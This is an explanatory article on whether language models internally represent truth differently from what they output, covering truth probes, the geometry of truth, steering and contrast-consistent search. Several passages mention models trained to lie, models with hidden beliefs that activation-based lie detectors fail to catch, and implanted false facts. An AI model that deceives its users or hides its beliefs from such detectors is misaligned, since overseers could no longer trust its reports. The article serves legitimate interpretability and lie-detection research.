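# Internal truth representations in language models that diverge from their stated outputs

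## What does it mean for a model to represent one thing and say another?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by computing how probable each possible next word is, and they compute many intermediate numbers in the process. Researchers have found that a small classifier trained on those numbers can often separate true statements from false ones, and that it sometimes favours the true answer to a question when the model favours a false one. Such cases raise the questions of whether a model can contain information about truth that its output does not reflect, and whether learning to predict text is enough to produce that information.

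*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) opens with the question "Is Sting a police officer?" A language model assigns high probability to "yes", although Sting is a musician who used to sing in a band named the Police. A classifier applied to the model's internal state outputs "no". The study used GPT-J and the older GPT2-XL, which were trained only to predict text, not to please a user or conceal anything. The natural description of this result, that the model knows one thing and says another, assumes a lot about what the classifier has found.

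### Prediction and imitated error

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms the vector at each token separately. The vector at one token and one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. The model uses the final layer's activation at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

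Training gives the model the opening of a passage and adjusts its weights slightly to raise the probability it assigns to the token that came next. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers usually add post-training. For example, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and developers then train the model to give answers more like the higher-rated ones.

A language model is trained to predict text, whether or not the text is true. If people who write about cracking their knuckles mostly warn of arthritis, a model reduces its error by predicting the warning. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such outputs imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that have high likelihood on the training distribution. It contrasts them with errors of incomplete learning, such as the answer "14812" that the base model GPT-3 gave for 1241 × 123. A model that fits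 its training text more closely should make fewer multiplication errors but produce more imitative falsehoods.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. Of these, 437 remained after removing drafts that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, and the other 380 were written without that filter. The best result came from the largest GPT-3 model with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. The gap was larger for answers that were both true and informative (21% against 87%), because "No comment" counted as truthful.

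Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, also base models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. Given the question of what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 produced only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The filtering against GPT-3 lowers that model's absolute score, but it cannot easily explain the trend in GPT-Neo/J, which was not used in the filtering. Awkward wording is also unlikely to explain the trend, because the larger models did better when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words per question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The scores are for models from 2021, and post-training has since changed how models answer, but the mechanism remains. Later researchers have trained probes on these same questions.

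### Reading the output and reading the activations

Researchers can determine a model's stated output in several ways. The simplest is to let the model generate an answer, either by sampling each token according to its probability or by taking the most probable token at each step, as Lin and colleagues did for their main results. Another is to supply candidate answers and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them, which Liu and colleagues call querying. A third is to give the model a complete statement, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of "True" or "yes".

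Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turned this last method into a definition. Let *a*(*p*) be the total probability that the model gives to affirmative replies after "Is it the case that *p*?", and *d*(*p*) the total for negative replies. The model's credence in *p*, its strength of belief, is then

*cr*(*p*) = *a*(*p*) / (*a*(*p*) + *d*(*p*)).

The division is necessary because the model also assigns some probability to evasive replies. If "yes" has probability 0.3 and "no" has probability 0.1, the credence is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

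A model can generate a false sentence and still give "False" the higher probability when asked to judge it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2025 that asking models whether their own statements were truthful was already a strong way to catch lies, even lies that researchers had trained the models to tell. When a probe disagrees with a generated answer, it may therefore add nothing to what researchers could learn by asking the model to judge that answer.

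Probing uses the model's internal activations instead of its output. The experimenter runs many statements labelled true or false through the model, records an activation **h** for each (often at the final token), and fits a score **w**·**h** + *b* so that true statements tend to score above zero and false ones below. The model's weights stay fixed, and the probe's only input is **h**. The vector **w** is the candidate truth direction. More complicated probes exist, but most work on truth uses linear ones like this.

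A common measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false items above true ones. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe fitted on plain statements reached 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 on Qwen 3 8B when the statements appeared in the chat format that post-trained assistants use. The self-classification in Anthropic's study averaged 0.82. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe with a high AUROC can still misclassify many statements if its threshold is poorly chosen.

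### Two hypotheses about what training produces

If a probe separates true statements from false ones in a base model, one explanation is that the model learned to infer truth during training because truth helps to predict text. Truth would then be a latent variable, a quantity that never appears in the text but improves predictions once inferred. Similarly, the strength of two chess players helps to predict their moves even when the record of the game doesn't name them. The competing explanation, the imitation hypothesis, is that the model has learned only what people tend to write and in what circumstances. The probe would then be detecting how common or familiar a statement is, which resembles truth because people mostly write true things about simple matters.

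Imitative falsehoods alone cannot show which hypothesis is right, because a model that had inferred truth would still predict seven years of bad luck for breaking a mirror wherever the text seemed to call for it. The difference should appear in the model's activations. If truth is a latent variable, the activations for the superstition should differ from those for an equally common true statement.

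Some critics think the latent-variable hypothesis can be dismissed without experiments. Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a simple question-answering system built on a language model does not, properly speaking, have beliefs. Knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", he pointed out, does not amount to knowing a fact about the world. Herrmann and Levinstein object that the critics infer how a system works from what its training rewards. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains because it helps them reproduce. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly argues that representing the world could be an efficient way to make predictions.

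The reply succeeds against the armchair argument, but it establishes only a possibility. The same two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), were far from optimistic about the evidence available at the time. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* found that two early probing methods failed to generalise in very basic ways, and their online summary, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, treats whether language models have beliefs as largely an empirical question.

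### Four claims inside one

The statement that a model "knows" the right answer while giving the wrong one runs together four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Decodability: a probe can read from the activations whether a statement is true.
- Use: the model's later computations draw on what the probe reads.
- Identity: the quantity is truth, and not some other property that goes along with truth in the test data.
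- Origin: training on text prediction put it there.

A successful probe shows only that information can be decoded from a model's internal representations, and even this result needs careful checking. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that probes can extract significant information from networks with random weights, so a probe's score means little without a random-weights baseline. A probe may also memorise its training examples. One control is to scramble the labels and retrain the probe. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its performance on the real task and on the scrambled one. In the work Belinkov reviews, linear probes tended to have high selectivity and more complex probes low selectivity.

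Whether a model uses the information a probe finds is a causal question, so testing it requires intervening on the activations. Belinkov describes two such experiments with opposite results. Giulianelli and colleagues changed a model's activations in the direction indicated by a probe for grammatical number, and the model got better at matching verbs to subjects. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as parts of speech from the activations, and found that a property could be highly decodable even when erasing it did little harm to word prediction. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that information a linear decoder can extract is in a usable format, but that a system may contain useful, easily decoded information and never act on it. A failed probe also proves little, since the model may use the information in a form the probe cannot read.

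The identity claim is hard to test because experimenters need statements whose truth is settled and unambiguous. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that, for such statements, "true" coincides with "true and easily verifiable online" and with "accepted by the scientific community", so a probe fitted to one of these properties fits the others equally well. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* acknowledges that its own probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the probes failed. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a more ambiguous result. After experimenters implanted false facts in models by prompting or further training, standard truth probes mostly classified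 the implanted falsehoods as true and the corresponding facts as false. A probe that detects the model's beliefs should produce this result, but so would one that detects whatever the model had recently encountered in text.

The claim about origin bears most directly on the two hypotheses, and probing provides the weakest evidence for it. Belinkov cites an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a certain linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations, although its presence was incidental. Human raters may also reward true answers during post-training, so a truth direction in an assistant model could come from their ratings. Evidence about origin is therefore stronger when it comes from base models than from chatbots.

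### When a representation counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. All four come in degrees.

Accuracy requires that the representation be mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. A representation that marked "Paris is the capital of France" as false would not help explain why the model performs well. The standard does not apply to questions without agreed answers, such as those about free will or the merits of Keynesian economics.

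Coherence requires consistency between related statements. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict, and a sentence and its negation should get opposite ones.

Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects. A direction that separates true from false statements about the sizes of numbers but fails on statements about the locations of cities does not meet this requirement.

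Use requires the representation to guide the output as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a prompt in which someone is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an experimenter pushes the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model's recommendation changes from the umbrella to the newspaper, that is evidence of use.

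Accuracy and coherence alone are too weak to identify a representation of truth, because "believed by most Westerners" could satisfy both about as well as "true". Coherence, uniformity and use together narrow down what a probe might have found. None of the four criteria concerns origin, so a representation could meet them all and still come from post-training. Current detectors fall short of these criteria. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 reasoning models with hidden beliefs that he verified in their written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie.

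Another tradition defines belief by behaviour. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) looked for logical consistency and sensitivity to new information in a model's answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains, including kidney disease screening. They inferred a single number, the degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. A belief defined this way can conflict with a particular output but never with the outputs as a whole, so a representation of truth that appears only in the activations would not count as a belief.

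Hofweber and colleagues raise a different objection, that a state can carry information without being a belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs about animals. Representing the world is not enough either, since imagination also does that. A false belief is defective because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. They argue that a base model's internal states need only fit the training text, so a simpler but inaccurate picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted that text better. Post-training that rewards truthfulness might turn these states into beliefs, although they allow that it may tie the states only to what the raters take to be true. They also grant that a base model may build an accurate model of the world because this helps it predict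 text, so their argument against attributing beliefs to base models does not settle whether prediction training gives them a representation of truth.

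## How is a truth direction found from labelled statements?

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier to tell true sentences from false ones using only a language model's activations. They expected this to work because the truth of a sentence affects what is likely to follow it. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text will often explain that this is an old misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to discuss the other planets.

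### A classifier tested on unseen topics

Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they built each true sentence from one row of a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false one by taking a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites. Two people checked these, and Azaria and Mitchell removed 48 that at least one of them questioned.

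Azaria and Mitchell used two base models with 32 layers each, OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-2-7B. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it did not produce a single truth direction. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT at layer 20 and 83% for LLaMA-2 at layer 16, compared with 50% for guessing. For LLaMA-2, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training text contained more about cities than about elements.

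Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can reach alone. As a rough equivalent, Azaria and Mitchell trained the same classifier on sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, and it reached only 54% accuracy. In their scrambled-label control, accuracy on the training sentences was 62.5%, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so the classifier could memorise some examples but not enough to explain its success.

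OPT did poorly when asked directly. It reached 54% accuracy on new sentences when given a few labelled examples, and never exceeded 52% without examples. The activations therefore contained information that these prompts did not extract. However, OPT may have scored close to chance because it could not do the task in that format, so this result is weak evidence that it represented one answer and stated another.

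Sentences that OPT wrote provide a better test. Azaria and Mitchell gave it a true statement and let it continue, taking the most probable token at each step. Human judges found 48.6% of the 245 factual sentences it produced to be true. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 on these sentences at layer 28. Its accuracy was 64%, and rose to 71% after Azaria and Mitchell used some of the sentences to set the threshold. The classifier could therefore detect some of OPT's errors from the model's activations.

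Azaria and Mitchell suggest that this can happen because a model commits to one token at a time. In one of their examples, a model writes that the town of Tiztoutine is "located in the republic of" and then has to name a republic. Tiztoutine is in Morocco, a kingdom, so the model writes "Niger". Despite the paper's title, errors of this kind involve no attempt to deceive. The classifier's training sentences were all affirmative, as *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on negated ones.

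### Statements that differ in little except truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a linear truth direction in three base models from the LLaMA-2 family, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether a model represents truth in the same way across very different statements. To keep this separate from the question of how much the models know, they wrote simple statements that the models were very likely to get right:

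- locations, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China"
- translations, such as "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'"
- comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, using either "larger than" or "smaller than"
- negations of the location and translation statements with "not"
- pairs of location statements joined by "and" or "or"

Marks and Tegmark designed these sets to remove easy shortcuts. If false city statements used countries chosen at random, a statement ending in "China" would usually be true, because China has many large cities. They therefore drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones. To balance the "and" statements between true and false, they made each half true with probability 1/√2, independently of the other, so that both halves were true with probability (1/√2)² = 1/2. They also tested probes on less tidy statements from earlier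 work, including Azaria and Mitchell's sentences about companies.

### Locating the information by patching

Most of a model's activations may have nothing to do with truth. Marks and Tegmark narrowed the search by patching, which replaces an activation from one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another.

They gave the model two city statements, one labelled TRUE and one labelled FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and saved all the activations. Next they reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the activation at one token and one layer with the one from the Toronto run. The later layers computed from the replaced activation, and they measured how far the output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

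In LLaMA-2-13B, swaps had a large effect on the model's answer in three places. The first was the name of the city, where the swap in effect replaces Chicago with Toronto. The second was the end of the prompt in the later layers, where the activations already encode the word the model is about to output. The third was the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Because neither of these tokens names the city, Marks and Tegmark concluded that the model gathers information about the whole statement there. They took the activations for their main experiments from these tokens, using the full stop at layer 15 for the 13B model. The 7B model showed the same pattern, while the 70B model showed it for cities but not for translations.

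Patching replaces a whole activation, so it shows where the model holds information relevant to the answer but not what that information is. The swapped vector might encode that the statement is true, or only that Toronto and Canada are associated.

### From visible clusters to probes that transfer

For the rest of the study's probing work, Marks and Tegmark ran each statement by itself, so nothing in the prompt raised the question of truth. They began with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using the labels. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements formed separate clusters along the top two components, partly because the statements within a set differ in little besides their truth. A more informative result is that the main component for the city statements also separated true from false in several other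 sets, including some of the untidy ones. The directions for different sets did not always align, particularly those for statements and their negations.

Marks and Tegmark then trained probes on one set of statements and tested them on others. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on number comparisons classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with all three training methods. The two sets share neither a subject nor a sentence pattern, so a probe could not transfer between them by recognising particular words. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer further. They explain that some features accompany truth in one set and falsehood in the other, so those features stop being useful to a probe trained on both.

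A statement's probability can correlate with its truth. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and log-probability is 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations, so a probe could do well on either set by detecting probable text. For the negated statements, the correlations are −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the statement false.

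A probe that succeeds on both affirmative and negated statements therefore cannot be relying on probability alone. A linear probe also could not succeed by adding a feature for probability to a feature for the word "not". Probable statements tend to be true without "not" and false with it, and improbable statements tend to be the reverse, so no weighted sum of the two features classifies all four combinations correctly. The model would have to combine the features before the probe reads the activation.

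Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell probable text from improbable text. They had LLaMA-13B, an earlier model, write 10,000 passages that made no factual claim, each ending with either the most probable token or the hundredth most probable. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, but did worse than chance on sets where probable statements tended to be false. The models therefore represent something relevant to truth beyond the probability of the text. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that this control does not rule out other properties that accompany truth, such as being commonly believed.

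### The mass-mean probe

The usual way to train a linear probe is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the predicted labels fit the real ones as well as possible. Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler alternative that needs no optimisation. Let **m**₁ be the average activation of the true statements and **m**₀ that of the false ones. The direction of a mass-mean probe is the difference

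**d** = **m**₁ − **m**₀,

and after centring the data, it classifies a statement as true if **d**·**h** is positive.

This probe can make errors when another feature varies strongly along a similar direction. If the test statements come from the same distribution as the training statements, a correction helps. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting from each one the average of its own class. It records how the activations vary for reasons other than truth. The corrected probe uses the weights

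**w** = Σ⁻¹**d**,

which reduce the influence of directions in which each class is already spread out. This is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method.

A two-dimensional example shows how the direction that classifies best can differ from the direction along which truth is represented. Suppose every activation equals *t*(1, 0) + *f*(1, 1). Here *t* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *f* is some unrelated feature that takes the value +2 or −2 independently of truth. There are four possible activations:

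| Statement | *f* | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | +2 | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| True | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False | +2 | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| False | −2 | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 0), which points exactly along the direction that encodes truth. However, it misclassifies half of the points, giving the true point (−1, −2) a negative score and the false point (1, 2) a positive one. The direction (1, −1) classifies all four points correctly, because a change in *f* moves the activation along (1, 1), which leaves this score unchanged.

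Logistic regression approaches (1, −1), since on separable data it converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The corrected probe does too, after an adjustment to Σ. Within each class, the activations deviate from their average by (2, 2) or (−2, −2), so every entry of Σ is 4 and the matrix has no inverse. The same problem arises with real activations, because they have thousands of dimensions and experimenters usually have fewer examples than that. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) adds a small number λ to each diagonal entry to make the matrix invertible. In the example, the corrected direction is then proportional to (4 + λ, −4). It approaches (1, −1) as λ shrinks and the mean difference as λ grows.

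*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses "filter" for the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and "pattern" for the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. In the example, (1, −1) is the filter and (1, 0) is the pattern. A probe's accuracy measures how well it works as a filter, but doesn't establish that the model represents truth along the probe's weights or that adding those weights to an activation changes only truth. Adding (1, −1) to the false point (1, 2) gives (2, 1), which makes *t* +1 but also lowers *f* from 2 to 1. Sadeghi and Becker show that multiplying an ideal filter by the covariance matrix of all the activations recovers the pattern. Here that matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0).

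In the example, the mean difference finds the truth direction only if *f* is independent of truth. If *f* were +2 for three quarters of the true statements and one quarter of the false ones, the averages would be (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the mean difference would point along (2, 1). The accuracy of a mass-mean probe's direction therefore depends on how well other features are balanced between the true and false statements in its data.

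The angle between the two directions varies in real models. It is commonly measured by its cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports median cosines between probe weights and pattern of 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, for 150 probes that distinguished successful from failed internal states on various tasks. The cosine between the mean difference and the pattern was 0.99 in both models. By contrast, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines between logistic regression and the mean difference of 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty, and 0.98 or more for compassion. The cosine was lowest where the two classes overlapped most.

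### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the models' outputs depend on the truth directions their probes had found. They gave the model two labelled translations, followed by a new one and the words "This statement is:". While the model processed the new statement, they added a truth direction to its activations if the statement was false, or subtracted it if the statement was true. They did this at the tokens that patching had identified. The directions came from data on cities, number comparisons or likely text, never from translations.

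They measured the effect with the gap between the probability of "TRUE" and that of "FALSE". Let *G*₁ be the average gap for true statements, *G*₀ the average for false statements, and *G*\* the average for false statements after the intervention. The normalised effect is

(*G*\* − *G*₀) / (*G*₁ − *G*₀).

For example, if the gap is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, an intervention that raises the gap for false statements to 0.45 has an effect of 1.05 / 1.4 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the intervention does nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true statements. Each cell below gives the effect of turning false into true, followed by the effect of turning true into false.

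| Source of the direction | 13B, mass-mean | 13B, logistic | 70B, mass-mean | 70B, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities and negations | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.95 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 1.01 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 1.03 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
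| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.46 |

A direction found from statements about cities can make LLaMA-2-13B label false Spanish translations as true almost as confidently as correct ones. This is good evidence that the model's later computations use something along that direction. The evidence that they use truth rather than probability is weaker, because true translations also tend to be probable ones, with a correlation of 0.95. The mass-mean direction from likely text also had a substantial effect, although probes trained on that text classified truth poorly overall. In the 13B model, its effect was even larger than that of the direction from both kinds of number comparison. Trying the same intervention on negated translations, where truth and probability diverge, would have been a better test.

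Mass-mean directions were far more effective than logistic regression directions in the 13B model, but the difference was small in the 70B model and sometimes reversed. The comparison also favours the mass-mean method. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement's activation gave the same probe score as the average true statement. The mass-mean vector is therefore as long as the distance between the two averages. For a direction at an angle to the mean difference, the vector's length is that distance multiplied by the cosine of the angle. In the two-dimensional example, the mass-mean vector has length 2 and the logistic regression vector has length √2. Logistic regression may therefore have had less effect partly because it moved the activations less.

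Sadeghi and Becker removed this problem in three newer post-trained models (LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it). They compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. On TruthfulQA, the direction that classified true answers best shifted the models towards true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did. No direction between the two was clearly better than the mean difference. For positive against negative sentiment, the direction that classified best steered about as well as the mean difference, so the gap in steering depends on the concept.

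### More abstract with scale and depth?

Marks and Tegmark also claim that larger models represent more abstract properties. Their clearest example uses statements that compare two numbers. In the 7B model, these statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds separated in a common direction.

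Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression across the layers of the 13B model. The directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. They suggest that the early layers represent something like close association, as between "Beijing" and "China", which correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Later layers, they suggest, compute a property that correlates with truth in both.

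Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested the claim about scale on more models, both base and post-trained. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on their negations. The probes generalised on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B. The newer 8B model matched the older 13B one, so general capability may matter more than the number of parameters. The test was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success.

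The study also included the random-weights check recommended in Belinkov's review. On statements about animals, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained weights and 0.50 to 0.58 with random ones. Because Llama-3.1-8B is a base model, training on text prediction alone was enough to create the separation between true and false statements.

Other work supports the claim about depth. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probe accuracy peaks in the middle layers across models and datasets. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that the truth directions for different categories of statement are arranged similarly across fourteen small language models. This arrangement is absent at the embedding layer, before the model has processed the tokens, so later layers must compute it.

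Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on depth in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, where they probed every layer of four post-trained models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 it ranked the negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, and it generalised to them only in the middle layers. A probe can therefore be highly accurate on its own dataset at a layer where the model has not yet computed a representation of truth.

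Poulis and colleagues also found limits that do not appear with simple factual statements. They used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which require a model to recall several facts and count. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did worse on sums with two or three. They did not test whether the models could do these sums, so some of the arithmetic failures may have occurred because the models did not know the answers.

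Even for simple facts, the direction depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct, the direction they found was almost perpendicular to the one they found by presenting the statement alone. Marks and Tegmark used only statements presented alone for their probes, so their direction may not be the one a model uses when asked a question.

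## Can a truth direction be found without labels?

Azaria and Mitchell, like Marks and Tegmark, trained their probes on labelled statements, and labels record what people believe. The difference between belief and truth hardly matters for a statement like "The city of Baghdad is in China". But if the labels include a misconception that the experimenters share, a direction for "what people believe" fits the labels better than a direction for truth. Labels are also hardest to get for questions that a model can answer and people cannot, which is where a probe would be most useful. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows.

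*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed using logical consistency in place of labels. "Yes" and "no" cannot both be the correct answer to a clear-cut question, so a representation of truth should take opposite values for the two answers. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a language model to behave this way. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that does, without using labels or the model's outputs.

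### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts with a set of yes-no questions and completes each with both answers to form a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one text in each pair is true. Other mutually exclusive answers also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review. The experimenter records an activation for each text, usually at the last token.

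The most conspicuous difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A normalisation step removes it. If **m**⁺ is the average activation of all the "Yes" texts and **m**⁻ that of all the "No" texts, the two activations of a pair become

**h**⁺ − **m**⁺ and **h**⁻ − **m**⁻.

The "Yes" and "No" texts then no longer form separate clusters. The hope is that the main difference left within each pair is that one text is true and the other false.

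A linear probe turns each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1, *p* = σ(**w**·**h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Call this number *p*(Yes) for the text ending in "Yes" and *p*(No) for the other. Each should represent the probability that its text is true, so the two should add up to 1. CCS adjusts **w** and *b* to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

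consistency loss = [*p*(Yes) − (1 − *p*(No))]²

confidence loss = min{*p*(Yes), *p*(No)}²

Neither loss is enough alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a consistency loss of zero but a confidence loss of 0.25. A probe that always outputs 0 has a confidence loss of zero but a consistency loss of 1.

Suppose a probe gives *p*(Yes) = 0.9 and *p*(No) = 0.2 for a question. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. Both *p*(Yes) and 1 − *p*(No) estimate the probability that the answer is yes, so CCS averages them to get (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. This is above 0.5, so the probe's answer is "Yes".

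The answer is "Yes" only if the direction points towards truth. A direction that points towards falsehood separates the two texts just as well, and the losses don't determine which of the two CCS has found. Reversing the probe in the example gives 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss is still 0.01. The confidence loss falls to 0.01, but only because its formula rewards outputs near 0 and not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by taking the minimum of *p*(Yes), *p*(No), 1 − *p*(Yes) and 1 − *p*(No). The corrected confidence loss is 0.01 for both versions of the probe.

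Burns and colleagues chose the sign by trying both on each test set and reporting the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also described a way to choose it without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides of the probe, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. Whichever side the joined statement falls on is then the false side. Bashkansky et al. (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used such conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. The method works only if the model represents whether a conjunction is true.

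CCS also depends on labels in a less visible way, because balancing a dataset requires knowing the answers. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct for half of the questions. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail without this balance, and the normalisation step may explain why. Suppose "Yes" is correct for 90% of the questions, and truth adds +1 to the activation of a true text and −1 to that of a false one. The average contribution is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 among the "Yes" texts and −0.8 among the "No" texts. Normalisation subtracts these averages, so the two versions of a typical question differ by only 0.4 along the truth direction instead of 2, and other features can more easily stand out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS needs data with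 clear positive and negative cases.

### Accuracy on six early models

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, identifying the topic of a text, choosing the ending of a story and answering questions about a passage. For most of these tasks, the correct answer depends on a text in the prompt, so the experiments mainly test whether a model represents the right answer to a task, and less whether it represents remembered facts as true.

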